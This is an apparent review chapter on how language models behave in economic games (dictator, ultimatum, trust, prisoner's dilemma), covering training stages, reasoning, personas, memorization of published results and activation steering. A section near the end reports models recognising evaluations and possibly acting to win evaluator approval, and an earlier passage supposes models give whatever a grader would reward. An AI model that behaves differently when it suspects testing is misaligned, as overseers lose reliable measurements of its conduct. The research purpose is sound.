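*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages: the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played each other for 200 rounds in seven games, including a trust game with one trustor and two trustees. When the models could see the last 40 rounds, both post-trained versions cooperated less on average than the base model in all six games with a yes-or-no choice, including the trust game. In one of these games, where each player could pay to give money to two others, the base models did so about 54% of the time and the models from the final training stage only 9% to 12% of the time.

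Post-training therefore doesn't always make models more generous. But the base models' 54% is close to 50% and hardly changed when the recipients stood to gain more, so these models may often have chosen almost at random. The post-trained models responded more to changes in the game. Showing them 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 8 to 11 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the base models. In a public goods game, they also cut their contributions more sharply when contributing became more expensive.

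Different stages of post-training can also have opposite effects. In single-round games, training on preferences or rewards raised contributions to the public good by about 9 points over the previous stage, but lowered cooperation in the trust game by about 4. The drop in the trust game varied so much between model families that it may be noise. In one family that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a late round of training in following instructions made the model more cooperative again.

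### Giving away more than half

Some assistants give away well over half the money. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training for helpfulness and politeness is responsible, but they did not check this by testing base versions of their models.

The idea that helpfulness training makes models generous has some support. Llama 3.3 70B offered far more when it played for itself against another AI than when it advised a person, as an assistant trained to put other people's interests ahead of its own might do. But developers train nearly all assistants to be helpful, and GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 make very low offers, so helpfulness training can't be enough on its own to produce large gifts.

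People's views about how models should play also count against the simplest version of the conjecture. Niszczota and Antoniou's British participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for a model acting as dictator. If raters with similar views scored a model's answers to these games, they would push it toward giving half, not more. Models would give more than half only if a general habit of deferring to the user carried over to strangers in a game. The two Mistral Small models in Cook and colleagues' experiment don't fit that account well, since they gave less when the researchers addressed them directly and the user received the money.

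The model families in *Coopshift* would allow a direct test, because their developers have released the intermediate versions. Researchers could give every version the same dictator and ultimatum instructions and see at which stage, if any, offers rise above half.

Another conjecture is that training teaches a model to give whatever answer seems likely to be rewarded by a grader. Such a model might share equally when a prompt looks like a test of fairness and keep everything when the prompt looks like a test of game theory. This would fit the finding that some models give different amounts when the wording changes, but so would several other explanations.

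### Does reasoning make a model selfish?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four developers, some with built-in reasoning and some without. Its title comes from a 2012 study in which people who decided quickly tended to cooperate more. In the dictator game, the model had 100 points and its partner had none, and the prompt stated no goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who would receive double. Each model played each game 100 times.

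| Models compared (without → with reasoning) | Average dictator gift | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% |

Gifts fell significantly in all four comparisons. The Claude result is the clearest evidence that reasoning itself caused the drop, because Li and Shirado tested the same model with its thinking mode off and on, whereas the models in the other pairs also differ in training.

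o1 gave nothing in 16 of its 100 games. Its average of 42 points and standard deviation of 18.3 are what we would get if it gave exactly half in the other 84. So o1 usually gave the same answer as GPT-4o and sometimes switched to the self-interested benchmark of giving nothing, rather than settling on a smaller share. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did settle on a smaller share, giving fairly consistent amounts of around 30 points.

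Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason step by step in a public goods game, where each of four players could keep 100 points or put them in a pot that the experimenter would double and divide equally. A contributor gets back only 50 of their own 100 points, but everyone ends up with 200 if all four contribute. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time after 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut its contributions by more than half.

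Later evidence is mixed. Microsoft built Phi 4 Reasoning by training Phi 4 further. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, it gave much less than Phi 4 when advising Player A or when addressed directly, but the two models gave almost the same amount when they played Player A themselves. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave about a quarter or more as dictators in Polachek and colleagues' experiment. The much older GPT-3.5 gave more when Mei and colleagues asked it for an explanation.

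Reasoning might make a model give less weight to the other player's interests, or it might make the model treat the game as a problem of earning as many points as possible. One of GPT-4o's chains of thought suggests the second explanation. It ended with the step "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not told the model to pursue its own interest. Similarly, *Sparks of Rationality* found that models with thinking switched on, when given no explicit instructions, chose the gamble with the highest average payoff, and those choices involved no other player.

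Reasoning did not consistently make models accept smaller ultimatum offers, as it should if it simply made them selfish. The lowest offer o1 would accept averaged 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 for GPT-4o, a difference just short of significance. DeepSeek-R1's minimum was 22 points, more than twice DeepSeek-V3's, and Claude's minimum was also higher with its thinking mode on. Claude also kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player who will never meet the partner again would keep the points.

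DeepSeek-R1's gifts also depended on the instructions. It gave 28% in Li and Shirado's game and almost nothing in Polachek and colleagues' version, which told dictators that the smallest gift would earn them the most. This would make sense if reasoning leads a model to work out the task's goal and pursue it. A model's reason for aiming for the highest score matters less when nobody has told it what to aim for, because it will act selfishly either way. A useful experiment would be to state different goals, such as earning the most points or dividing them as the model thinks best, and run each version with thinking on and off.

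Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback produces the spontaneous generosity. They trace the calculated greed to reasoning techniques with roots in programs that play poker, a game in which one player's gain is another's loss. They offer this only as a possible explanation, and their experiments don't test it.

### Assigning a character

A model's training and built-in reasoning set its default play, but a sentence in the prompt can override it. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, created 450 simulated participants by giving GPT-3.5 one of 15 role prompts and varying details such as capitalization and the partner's pronoun. An altruistic prompt might describe "a selfless philanthropist", and a competitive one "a ruthless equities trader". The control prompts were "You are a helpful assistant", "You are a participant in a psychology experiment"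 and a blank line.

| Type of role prompt | Average dictator gift |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% |
| Cooperative | 38% |
| Control | 18% |
| Selfish | 5% |
| Competitive | 3% |

GPT-3.5 evidently adjusted its giving to suit each description. But it didn't give significantly more when described as altruistic than when described as cooperative. Altruistic characters most often gave half and rarely gave away most of the money, so GPT-3.5 seems to associate generosity in this game with an equal split.

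The control group gave less than GPT-3.5 did in other studies, where it gave 35% or about half. This is probably because Phelps and Russell's instructions include "The object is to earn money for yourself". Prompts for generous characters therefore contained conflicting instructions, and the results partly show which one the model followed. Even a single word can define the role. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* uses "generous" and "selfish" prompts to look for the causes of giving inside a model.

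In the ultimatum game, a model's assigned role can conflict with its need to reach a deal. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which were told to be greedy, fair or selfless as proposers and responders. The models played 2,700 games, each over how to split $10. If the responder rejected an offer, the proposer could make another, for up to five rounds.

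Two fair players always reached a deal. Two greedy players did so in about 94% of games, which is surprising because Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy proposer to claim at least 70% of the money and a greedy responder to hold out for at least 60%. These demands add up to more than the whole pot, so in every deal between two greedy players, at least one settled for less than its role required. The models nearly always chose a strategy that matched their role, such as "proposing greedily", but the amounts for greedy and selfless players did not match what Yadav and colleagues expected.

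Yadav and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may keep models from fully playing extreme roles. That may be right, but a greedy person would also rather take $4 than nothing, and the 70% and 60% thresholds are the researchers' own estimates of how greedy people behave.

### Political identity and emotion

Base models can take on characters too. For *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) generated long life stories from interview questions and had base models continue them as the person described. They used these simulated people to repeat four experiments in which American Democrats and Republicans played the dictator or trust game with members of both parties. The table shows how much more money players gave or sent to members of their own party than to those of the other party. The base version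 of Mistral Small simulated the players in the table.

| Experiment | People | Model with life story only | Model with year and consistency checks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 2.40 | 1.14 | 2.38 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 1.94 | 1.12 | 1.75 |

The match was close only when Moon and colleagues also told the model what year it was and checked that its answers stayed consistent with the character. With only the life story, the model greatly underestimated partisan favoritism.

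In the 2014 experiment, the model's average dictator gift across both parties and both kinds of recipient was 3.90, compared with 3.18 for people. In the 2019 experiment, the model gave 3.62 and people gave 3.83. This base model, at least, was not consistently more generous than people. Moon and colleagues argue that training models as assistants weakens negative human traits. Their evidence that this training changes models is that assistants are worse than base models at predicting what people write on Reddit, which doesn't show how the training affects gifts.

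They also swapped the instructions, dates and participants between experiments. In the dictator game, replacing the 2014 study's instructions with the 2019 study's widened the partisan gap by 1.18, while changing the year widened it by 0.40. The researchers who ran the 2019 study had suggested that favoritism grew because the country had become more divided. The simulation suggests that wording was a larger cause, perhaps because the later instructions ended with a reminder in bold of the other player's party. Only an experiment with people could confirm this, since models may be more sensitive to such reminders than people.

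Emotions can also change how models play. In *Sparks of Rationality*, dictator gifts were larger after sadness was induced. The paper compares two ways of inducing an emotion: describing it in the prompt, and adding a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activity. When the small model Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble, a prompt describing even mild fear made it refuse every gamble. Changing its internal activity made it more cautious, but it still gambled more when the expected payoff was higher, as a frightened person might.

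The model's chains of thought also took on an emotional tone after the internal change, whereas after an emotional prompt the model wrote calmly and discussed the emotion as part of the task. In the paper's illustration, the model reasons that it should avoid gambles because the user wants it to show fear. Likewise, a model that gives more after a prompt about sadness could be acting out how it thinks a sad person would behave.

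## Are the models repeating the results of published experiments?

A model can play a ruthless trader or a sad person because its training text describes such people. That text probably also describes the dictator game, since decades of articles and textbooks report how people played it. A model that gives away half the money may therefore be reciting, which means giving the answer that its training text associates with a known experiment, without working it out from the payoffs. If so, its humanlike answer would reflect the published literature, and we would learn very little from it about the model's social preferences.

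### What GPT-4 knows about human dictators

Some models can predict roughly how people play. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, by Valerio Capraro and two colleagues, compared GPT-4's predictions with what people did in dictator games. The averages in the table come from 94 experiments with the standard game, and the other rows come from the 41 of these that reported full distributions.

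| | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Share giving nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Share giving half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Share giving everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted the amounts around which human gifts cluster, but it overestimated people's generosity. It also correctly predicted that fewer dictators give when the rules let them take money from the recipient. But it predicted that dictators in those games would give about 18% on average, whereas human dictators took about 17%.

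GPT-4 doesn't seem to have repeated the results of individual papers. If it had, its predictions should have been more accurate for famous experiments and for those published before its training text ended in 2021. Capraro and colleagues found that the gap between its predictions and the results did not depend significantly on how often a paper had been cited or when it was published.

GPT-4 also played differently from how it predicted people would play. It predicted that about 16% of people would give exactly half, but it gave half in all 30 of Mei and colleagues' runs. Its gifts were therefore not random draws from the distribution it predicted for people, though it could still have been repeating the split described as fair in the literature.

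### Reciting, following a norm and calculating

A model could arrive at an equal split in at least three ways:

- It could recite a figure it has read about this particular experiment.
- It could follow a general norm, such as "share a windfall equally", that it absorbed from stories, advice and arguments that have nothing to do with economics.
- It could work out what both players would receive from each possible gift and pick the division that ranks highest under some social preference.

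The standard game can't distinguish between these explanations, because all of them can lead a model to give $5 out of $10. Changing the payoffs helps. For example, Dodivers and Rafai's multiplier separated ChatGPT-3.5's fixed focal point from ChatGPT-4o's apparent altruism. But a fixed gift could come from either a recited figure or a norm of giving half of what you have, and a model has to do some calculation to apply a norm of equal payoffs.

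Disguising the game is less informative, because a disguise such as Cook and colleagues' currency trade can also change which norm applies.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the solutions of well-known games. People can't carry out the full calculation that theory prescribes, so their choices deviate from the textbook solution by some amount δ. A model can skip the calculation because the solution is already in its training text, which Teo expresses as

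human choice = textbook solution + δ

model's choice = textbook solution

This formula predicts that models will give nothing in the dictator game. DeepSeek-R1 came close to that in one experiment, but most models give about half, and studies that Teo lists also found models to be fairer than people. Models may well retrieve their answers from the literature, but the literature contains both the textbook solution, which is to give nothing, and the results of experiments with people. The formula covers only the textbook solution.

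Other researchers think that models absorb general patterns. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that the effect of wording on models' risky choices varied across everyday scenarios, and concluded that the models were not just repeating experiments. It attributed the choices to patterns in language that carry human rules of thumb. In *General Social Agents* (2025), simulated people predicted human choices in new settings when their prompts drew on behavioral theory, but failed when the prompts had no theory. This suggests that the underlying model had learned how different kinds of people behave, but what it learned about people needn't determine its own choices.

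### A dispute about a different game

The most direct exchange about whether models are reciting published results concerns the naming game, in which players meet in random pairs and each picks a word from a list. Ariel Flint Ashery and two colleagues had copies of a language model play it, gaining 100 points when their words matched and losing 50 when they didn't. Whole populations of copies settled on one word. The researchers called this the spontaneous emergence of a social convention.

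Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the copies would also converge if each one recognized a coordination game and repeated how players behave in the games described in its training data. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what theory the setup resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified the type of game and the best move, and many also predicted the convergence. They doubt that disguising a game would help, because its structure remains recognizable, and suggest inventing a completely new one instead. They also note that prior knowledge can affect people in the same way, since economics students reach the theoretical outcome of coordination games more often than others.

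Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that knowing the game doesn't let a model predict which word will win, because all the words are worth the same. In their experiment, a small group of copies of the model that always used another word could also overturn an established convention. Copies that were only following the recommended strategy should have kept the old word. Flint Ashery and colleagues added that a model can recognize a game without relying on what it has read about it.

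The first of these arguments does not apply to the ultimatum game, for which published studies give a specific human answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede this in a footnote. In informal trials in early 2024, most models said they had based their ultimatum choices on published research. This is weak evidence that they were repeating published results, since a model's account of its own choice may be wrong, but it shows that the concern is realistic.

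Bin Tareaf later found that part of the apparent convention came from the order of the list. When all copies were given the same ten names in the same order, five models agreed on the first name on the list from the first interaction. These models needed 75 to 129 interactions to establish a convention when the list was shuffled separately for each copy, although they still settled on the same name. A shared preference for certain names can therefore produce agreement without any memory of an experiment.

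### A game the models could not recite

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a less famous game, in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is safe, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In the original experiment with 108 people, the most common request was 17, three steps down from 20.

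In early 2024, Gao and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, play the shekel game 1,000 times each. All except GPT-3.5 tended to ask for 19 or 20 shekels, and no model matched the human distribution. Yet other studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, a much better-known game that measures the same skill. Its players choose numbers and try to come closest to a fraction of the average. When Gao and colleagues asked the models to reproduce each game's instructions, the models succeeded 75% to 100% of the time for the beauty contest and almost never for the shekel game. The researchers suggest that memorization may explain some of the models' humanlike play in classic experiments.

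The comparison is suggestive, but the two games differ in more than how well known they are. Some models also got the simple rules of the shekel game wrong. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, treated the bonus as going to the player who asked for one shekel more.

Exposure to an experiment's results can make a model play more like people, at least in that experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so when they could consult the original article. After further training on the original participants' choices and explanations, GPT-4o produced a distribution that did not differ significantly from the human one.

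Gao and colleagues warned that their results could change if later models memorized the game. In 2026, Bin Tareaf found that the average distance between Qwen3-32B's choices and people's was about 0.6 shekels, compared with 5.7 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The larger model may reason better, or its training data may have included more text about the game.

### Paying responders to reject

In August 2026, Bin Tareaf applied a changed-payoff test to the ultimatum game, in a study that tests models with a set of games called SILICA. The study covered twelve open models with about 4 to 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

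Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests with a margin of 5 percentage points to compare twelve models with humans in the standard games. No model matched the human average of 28% in the dictator game, and only Qwen2.5-14B matched the human average offer of 40% in the ultimatum game. Of the other eleven models, seven made ultimatum offers between 47% and 51%, one offered 60%, and three offered 20% to 22%.

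Most of these models were evidently not repeating the average human offer. They could still have been repeating published results, because an equal split is also one of the most common human offers in the literature. Araujo and Uhlig think copying plays little role in their models' offers, some of which were far above what people usually propose.

Bin Tareaf also wrote three altered versions of each game. The first has a new story and new labels but the same payoffs, and the second also changes the numbers. The third changes the payoffs so that the usual human choice is no longer advantageous. In this version of the ultimatum game, the pot is 100 points and a responder who rejects an offer receives 40. A responder who wants as many points as possible should therefore reject anything below 40. One who repeats the usual human behavior would reject offers below roughly a third of the pot and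 accept the rest.

Only offers between about 30 and 40 points can distinguish these two responders, and most models never made such offers when they played against copies of themselves. Bin Tareaf therefore presented each model with nine fixed offers from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each. The table shows how the models' thresholds changed when rejection began to pay. A threshold of 30 means the model rejected 30 but accepted the next higher offer, 33.

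| Effect of paying 40 points for rejection | Models |
|---|---|
| Threshold where the payment puts it | R1-Distill (rejects 37, accepts 40) |
| Threshold rises | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Threshold falls | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral 7B (50 to 45) |
| Threshold appears near the human value | Qwen3-32B (none to 30) |
| No clear threshold after the change | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 |
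| Threshold does not move | Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Gemma 2 |

R1-Distill, the only reasoning model, rejected offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40. Qwen3-32B rejected 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have given it 7 and 3 points more. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorized human threshold.

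Bin Tareaf counts only R1-Distill as responding fully to the payment, which may be too strict. Qwen2.5-7B's threshold rose to 40, and accepting an offer of exactly 40 pays the same as rejecting it. If the model rejected 40 and accepted 45, it lost no money by rejecting 40.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the game, whether they recognized the experiment. Their answers did not predict how they played. A test of only twelve models could easily miss a weak relationship, but the result supports Flint Ashery and colleagues' point that a model can recognize a game without repeating its published results.

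The repeated prisoner's dilemma provided more convincing evidence of recitation. People often stop cooperating in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned a player more whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B then cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in the final round of 32% of games. Defecting earned it less in the last round, just as in the earlier ones, so the most likely explanation is that it had learned how such experiments usually end.

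### Would a fair responder hold out for 40?

A threshold of 40 is correct for a responder who cares only about their own points. For a fair-minded responder, the correct threshold also depends on what the proposer gets after a rejection, which Bin Tareaf does not specify. If the proposer gets nothing, as in the ordinary game, rejecting puts the responder 40 points ahead, which someone who dislikes inequality may want to avoid.

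In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, rejection is then worth 40 − 40b to the responder. Accepting an offer s of up to half the pot is worth s − a(100 − 2s). The responder accepts when

s ≥ (40 − 40b + 100a) / (1 + 2a)

The threshold is different if the proposer receives the other 60 points after a rejection, because the responder is then 20 points behind and rejection is worth 40 − 20a.

| Responder | Threshold if the proposer gets 0 | Threshold if the proposer gets 60 |
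|---|---|---|
| Selfish (a = 0, b = 0) | 40 | 40 |
| Average human estimates (a = 0.467, b = 0.331) | 38 | 40 |
| Stronger dislike of being ahead (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 35 | 40 |
| Dislikes only being ahead (a = 0, b = 0.2) | 32 | 40 |

The test suggests that R1-Distill took the payoffs into account. Its threshold lies between 37 and 40, which fits a selfish responder and one with average human preferences equally well, so the test doesn't show which of the two it resembles.

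Qwen3-32B's threshold, between 30 and 33, is harder to interpret. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people dislike being ahead no more than being behind, and under their assumptions the threshold can't be below 33.3. Qwen3-32B's threshold is slightly lower, which favors Bin Tareaf's interpretation. But Stanley and colleagues' participants disliked being ahead more than being behind. The last responder in the table has the same preference and would reject 30 but accept 33. That responder would also accept every offer in the standard game, which could explain why Qwen3-32B had no threshold there. A memorized boundary is therefore only one possible explanation.

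Even Qwen3-8B's acceptance of every offer could reflect a social preference. If the proposer gets nothing after a rejection, accepting produces 100 points in total and rejecting only 40. A responder who wanted to maximize the total would always accept, and so would one who put 60% of the weight on their own payoff and 40% on the other player's, the weighting that Mei and colleagues estimated for people. But a small model that answers "accept" whatever the payoffs would make the same choices.

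The two models whose thresholds fell are the clearest failures. Earning points for rejecting should never make a responder more willing to accept, unless they dislike being ahead so much that they would give up points just to reduce their lead. Qwen2.5-14B rejected an offer of 33 when rejecting earned it nothing, but accepted 20 when rejecting would have earned it 40.

The test would be better if the model were told that the proposer receives 60 points after a rejection. Every responder in the table would then have a threshold of 40, and a threshold near 30 from the model would be stronger evidence that it was reciting published results.

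SILICA can't establish how larger models behave, because it tested only small ones. The Qwen3 models ran with their optional thinking mode switched off. The one reasoning model, which was trained to imitate a larger model, completed only part of the experiment.

### Suspecting a test

A model that recognizes a famous game could also realize that it is being tested, which could affect how it plays. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how well developers can oversee recent models. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

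A model can consider the possibility without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a measure from Anthropic, the developer of Mythos 5.2, that comes closer to measuring an effect on behavior. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge linked internal signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much those choices changed or in which direction.

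None of these tests involved economic games, but a request to divide imaginary money with a stranger is easy to recognize as an experiment. A model might calculate every payoff correctly and still share equally because it expects an evaluator to approve, and a changed-payoff test would not detect this.

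## What happens inside a model when it decides how much to give?

Changing the payoffs shows whether a model's choices depend on them, but different internal processes can lead to the same gift. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can record the computation between the prompt and the answer, alter part of it, and see whether the gift changes. Outsiders can't do this with closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, so the evidence comes mainly from the open Llama and Qwen families.

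### Activations, features and steering

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. The list passes through layers, 32 in this model, and each layer adds adjustments to the numbers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final numbers into a probability for every possible next token.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a layer has only two numbers. They average (4, 2) when the prompt tells the model to be generous and (2, 5) when it tells the model to be selfish. The difference, (2, −3), is a direction that points from selfish to generous. Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model answers:

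h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the direction and α for the strength of the push. If the activations are (3, 1) and α is 0.5, steering changes them to (4, −0.5). A negative α pushes the model toward selfishness.

Single activations rarely have a clear meaning, because the model mixes many signals in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction and often corresponds to a recognizable topic. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) used one on Llama-3.3-70B while it played the ultimatum responder, in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. The ten most active features included "Economic tradeoffs and payoff structures in social contexts" and "Descriptions of experimental procedures and participant tasks in research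 studies". The model therefore probably represented the prompt partly as an experiment. The labels are only a guide, because another model, Claude, wrote them after reading text that activates each feature.

Activation patching tests whether particular features affect the answer. Researchers run a model on two prompts and copy the values of selected features from the first run into the second, leaving everything else alone. If the second answer moves toward the first, the copied features helped cause the difference between them.

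### From two prompts to a steering direction

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* applies these tools to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model, in a dictator game with $100. Two of its prompts are identical except that one calls the model "a generous decision maker" and the other "a selfish decision maker". A neutral prompt leaves out the adjective. The researchers calculated the average gift from the probabilities of the model's possible answers.

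| Prompt | Average gift |
|---|---|
| Generous | 49.1% |
| Neutral | 46.4% |
| Selfish | 22.1% |

The word "generous" raised the gift by less than 3 points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24. The model already gives almost as much by default as it does when playing a generous character, so most of the contrast between the two characters comes from the selfish one.

The sparse autoencoders for this model have about 8.4 million features across all layers. The researchers looked for features whose directions lined up with the difference in activations between the two prompts. They repeated the comparison with eight variations using other sums, such as $20 or $128, or other words, such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that pointed the same way every time, then selected the 2,048 most strongly linked to the contrast (0.024% of the total).

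They then sorted these candidates by the kind of task that activates them. On standard test questions, 327 features were relatively more active during quick judgments, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and 328 during multi-step problems, such as school arithmetic.

Patching the multi-step features changed the gift most. When the researchers kept the generous prompt but gave these features their values from the selfish prompt, the average gift fell by 10.3 points. Patching the quick-judgment features lowered it by only 1.0 point, and patching a random set of the same size from the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.6. The two prompts produce gifts 27 points apart, so changing fewer than 330 features closed more than a third of the gap.

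The multi-step features may have more effect than the quick-judgment ones simply because they are closer to the answer. They are most common in layers 21 to 26, while the quick-judgment features are most common in layers 13 to 20. Their larger effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model deliberates before it gives. Some features also seem to encode the answer itself. One makes the tokens "split" and "50" more likely, and another does the same for "zero" and "0". The researchers count "50" as a sign of fairness and "0" as a sign of self-interest, but a feature that promotes "50" may represent the number rather than fairness. Features linked to emotional words such as "sad" or "fun" had little effect on how much the model gave.

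The researchers built a steering direction by adding up the directions of the 655 sorted features, weighting each by how much its activity differed between the two prompts. Under the neutral prompt, a positive steering coefficient α moved gifts toward an equal split, and a negative one moved them toward zero. The direction also changed how the model played the ultimatum game, the trust game and a public goods game. As a trustor, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1.

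### A motive, a role or a number?

The direction comes from the words "generous" and "selfish", so it may represent an assigned role rather than anything that guides the model when it has no role.

The direction worked with neutral prompts, which contain neither word, and in games with different rules, so it is more than a reaction to one phrase in one game. That answers part of this objection, but adding the direction to the activations could still have the same effect as adding the word to the prompt. An actor playing a generous character would also give more as dictator, contribute more to a public good and send more as trustor. Researchers could test whether the model's ordinary gifts depend on these features by switching them off under the neutral prompt and checking whether the model still gives 46.4%.

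The direction could also represent larger numbers rather than generosity, because the more generous answer is almost always the larger number. Every prompt that the researchers used to build the direction asks for the amount that goes to the other player. The trust game asks for the amount sent, and the public goods game asks for the amount contributed. A prompt that asks how much to keep could test this, because steering toward generosity should lower the answer, while steering toward larger numbers should raise it.

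As a control, the researchers steered the model while it answered three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball, so the ball costs $1, although $2 is the tempting answer. Steering made almost no difference, which is evidence against a general effect on numerical answers. But the model may have given its replies too high a probability for modest steering to change them, since each puzzle has one correct answer, whereas a dictator can reasonably give any amount from 0 to 100. The researchers also steered the model in two open-ended tasks about risk and saving, because social preferences may be related to attitudes toward risk and time. A shift in those tasks could support that link or suggest that the direction isn't specifically social.

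The ultimatum responder is the most informative case because a larger number means demanding more. Steering toward generosity raised the minimum acceptable offer. A responder who only cared more about the proposer's payoff would accept lower offers, so the direction doesn't represent plain altruism. It could represent fairness, since in Fehr and Schmidt's formula a stronger dislike of getting less than the other player makes a responder reject more offers. It could also represent a tendency to answer closer to 50.

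Fan and colleagues define altruism in the opposite way, counting accepting an offer as altruistic and rejecting it as not. With their altruistic persona, Llama-3.3-70B began accepting offers at 10 tokens out of 100 instead of about 30, whereas the other study's altruistic responder is more demanding than usual.

How the smaller Llama model played without steering is hard to explain by any stable preference. It gave 46.4% in the dictator game, where each dollar was worth one dollar to the recipient, but sent only 16.4% in the trust game, where each dollar was tripled and some might come back. In the earlier example with tripled gifts, even a dictator who gave just enough to avoid ending up ahead of the recipient gave 25%. The dictator prompt asks the model how to "divide" $100, while the trust prompt asks how much to "send", so the near-equal split in the dictator game may partly be due to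 the word "divide".

A direction inside a model that controls a cooperative choice can depend more on the wording of the options than on the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with actions named "Cooperate" and "Defect". Three larger models cooperated in every round when they had to answer without reasoning, while Llama-3-8B nearly always defected. In Llama-3-8B, setting the value of one direction moved the model from certain defection to almost certain cooperation. The internal pattern remained when they rescaled the payoffs, but disappeared when they replaced the two words with neutral labels.

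### Directions built from dilemmas and characters

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, derived an altruism direction from moral dilemmas rather than from a game. Claude wrote 50 dilemmas, on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers, and Qwen 2.5-7B answered them under instructions that favored either other people or self-interest. Sun and Zhang used the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of instructions as the direction. When they added it at a strength of 3, the model's average dictator gift rose from $15 to $55 out of $100.

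This direction comes from written answers to dilemmas, so its effect is less likely to come from a pull toward larger numbers. The objection about roles still applies, because instructions produced both sets of answers.

Steering toward selfishness worked poorly. Gifts shrank slightly as the steering strength was lowered to −2, but stronger steering raised them again. Without instructions, the model already behaved much as it did when told to favor self-interest, so gifts had little room to fall, but this doesn't explain why they rose. Strong steering also made the answers less coherent, and some switched between English and Chinese. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may be separate directions rather than two ends of one scale.

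The two studies' models also have opposite defaults. Llama's resembles its generous character, while Qwen's resembles its selfish one. These defaults can change. A Qwen model of the same size and generation gave more than people did in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used different instructions.

Steering sometimes changed the model's explanations more than its choices. In a game where the model could compensate a player for an earlier loss, strong steering tripled the altruism rating that another model gave its answers, but raised the payment by only half. Sun and Zhang also built a direction for forgiveness. In trust games with a partner who had previously returned nothing, steering with this direction made the model's explanations sound more forgiving, but the model sent less money. Judging its motives from its explanations would therefore have been misleading.

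Another direction, for expecting altruism from others, changed the model's predictions about other players more than the altruism direction did, so generosity and the expectation of generosity seem partly separate inside this model. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that expected repayment could not explain how much their models sent.

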